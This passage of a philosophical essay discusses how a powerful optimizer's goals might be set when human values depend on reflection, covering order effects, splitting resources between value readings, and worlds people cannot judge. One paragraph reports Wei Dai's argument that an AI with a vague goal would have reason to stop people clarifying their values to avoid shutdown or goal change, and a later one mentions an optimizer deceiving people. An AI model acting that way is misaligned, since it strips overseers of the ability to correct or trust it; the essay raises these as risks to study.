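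3. She could use the procedure she would favour after ideal reflection. But this assumes that we already know what ideal reflection is, like telling a group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system.

If people endorse the procedure that changed their values, that doesn't solve the problem, because brainwashing can also produce such endorsement. Someone an optimizer had made to love paperclips might sincerely describe the change as coming to see the truth.

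Carlsmith's examples show how much the result of ideal reflection depends on the procedure. Suppose a novel containing no false statements or bad logic reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this must decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. People who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine might come to think that such experiences are the highest good. They may have discovered something that outsiders are missing, or they may have become addicted. People can't settle the dispute over the experience machine by reflection until they decide whether that reflection includes a visit.

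Carlsmith says only that different ways of reflecting might lead to different conclusions. Studies of order effects in philosophers' judgments don't help much here, because they lasted only minutes, and nobody has followed people through anything like ideal reflection.

In an invented example, a woman gives pleasure a weight of 50 out of 100 in a good life. One book argues for 100, another for 0, and each time she reads one, she moves halfway towards its conclusion. If she reads the book arguing for 100 first, she goes to 75 and then 37.5. In the opposite order, she goes to 25 and then 62.5. If she keeps rereading them alternately, her view ends up moving back and forth between about 33 and 67, so her final answer depends on when she stops.

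If she instead remembers every argument and gives each reading equal weight, each new one moves her less, and her view approaches 50 whichever book she starts with. The order in which people read arguments therefore affects their final view if recent arguments count for more, but not necessarily if they can weigh everything together. She could still disagree with someone who thinks one of the books is much better argued.

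Carlsmith also notes that few of the people he might become after reflection would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can reject such goals without knowing which of those people to trust. Reflection could therefore extend the first ground to more futures, but it would not settle the ones on which those people disagree. One reader of his essay adds that deferring to the outcome of reflection is a good bet for someone unsure of her values, because she has little to lose. But someone with firm convictions might lose something she considers worth fighting for.

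He concludes that people must create some of their values by choosing them, because there may be no finished self for reflection to discover. On that view, a person who would become a villain under ideal conditions is free to reject the villain's values. But if the verdict on a future depends on a choice people haven't made yet, an optimizer that acts before they choose makes the choice for them.

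### Dividing resources between readings

If a disagreement lasts, people could share the universe without resolving the disagreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for humans and digital minds. Armstrong is willing to let an AI keep a goal that would stay vague even with full knowledge, partly because he thinks extra resources add less and less to what people value. If so, an optimizer that spread its efforts over several goals would lose little.

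How much each side loses by splitting the universe depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows with the square root of resources, half the universe provides about 71% of the value of the whole. If value is proportional to resources, as a total hedonist believes, half provides only 50%. A 99 to 1 split in her favour would give her 99%, and the remaining hundredth might be plenty for people who want a good life in one galaxy. Dividing resources therefore works best when only one side wants a great deal of them.

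Wei Dai objects to Armstrong's proposal because an AI with a permanently vague goal could waste enormous resources on values that people might have had but don't. He adds that the AI would have a reason to stop people from clarifying their values, since they might then want to shut it down or change its goal. Armstrong presents the loss as necessary to avoid something worse. But if Wei Dai is right, people also need a way to correct the AI, and most of its safety would come from that.

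Sharing doesn't help when one side objects to what happens in the other's territory. Someone who considers willing servitude an atrocity won't be satisfied if it is confined to half of the galaxies. Sharing also fails when the dispute is about a single life, which can't be divided. An optimizer can't half-upload a woman to respect both views of whether she would survive uploading. And sharing does little for someone who is torn and finds both halves of the bargain repugnant.

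### What follows when nobody has a verdict

Carlsmith imagines meeting a vastly more intelligent version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This other self says that the patterns are a bit like happiness, that they probably aren't conscious, and that he can't explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his other self says that would be a terrible mistake.

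Most people will have no verdict on the mirrors themselves because they don't understand them. This doesn't show that the mirrors are acceptable, since people would also have no verdict on a dreadful world they couldn't understand. Letting an optimizer treat the lack of a verdict as permission would push it toward worlds too strange for anyone to judge.

It doesn't follow that the mirrors are a failure either. To fail, they would have to fall short of something people wanted, and nobody can say whether they do. A rule that counted every world people can't yet judge as a failure would also have ruled out much of what people now value, such as styles of music that earlier listeners didn't understand.

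A critic who has no verdict on the mirrors can still object to how an optimizer builds them. It might deceive people about them, remove the puppies to make room, or use up so much matter that nobody could try anything else. If the optimizer built a few mirrors in an otherwise empty region and left everyone free to study or dismantle them, these objections would mostly disappear, but people would still not know whether it had made anything of value.
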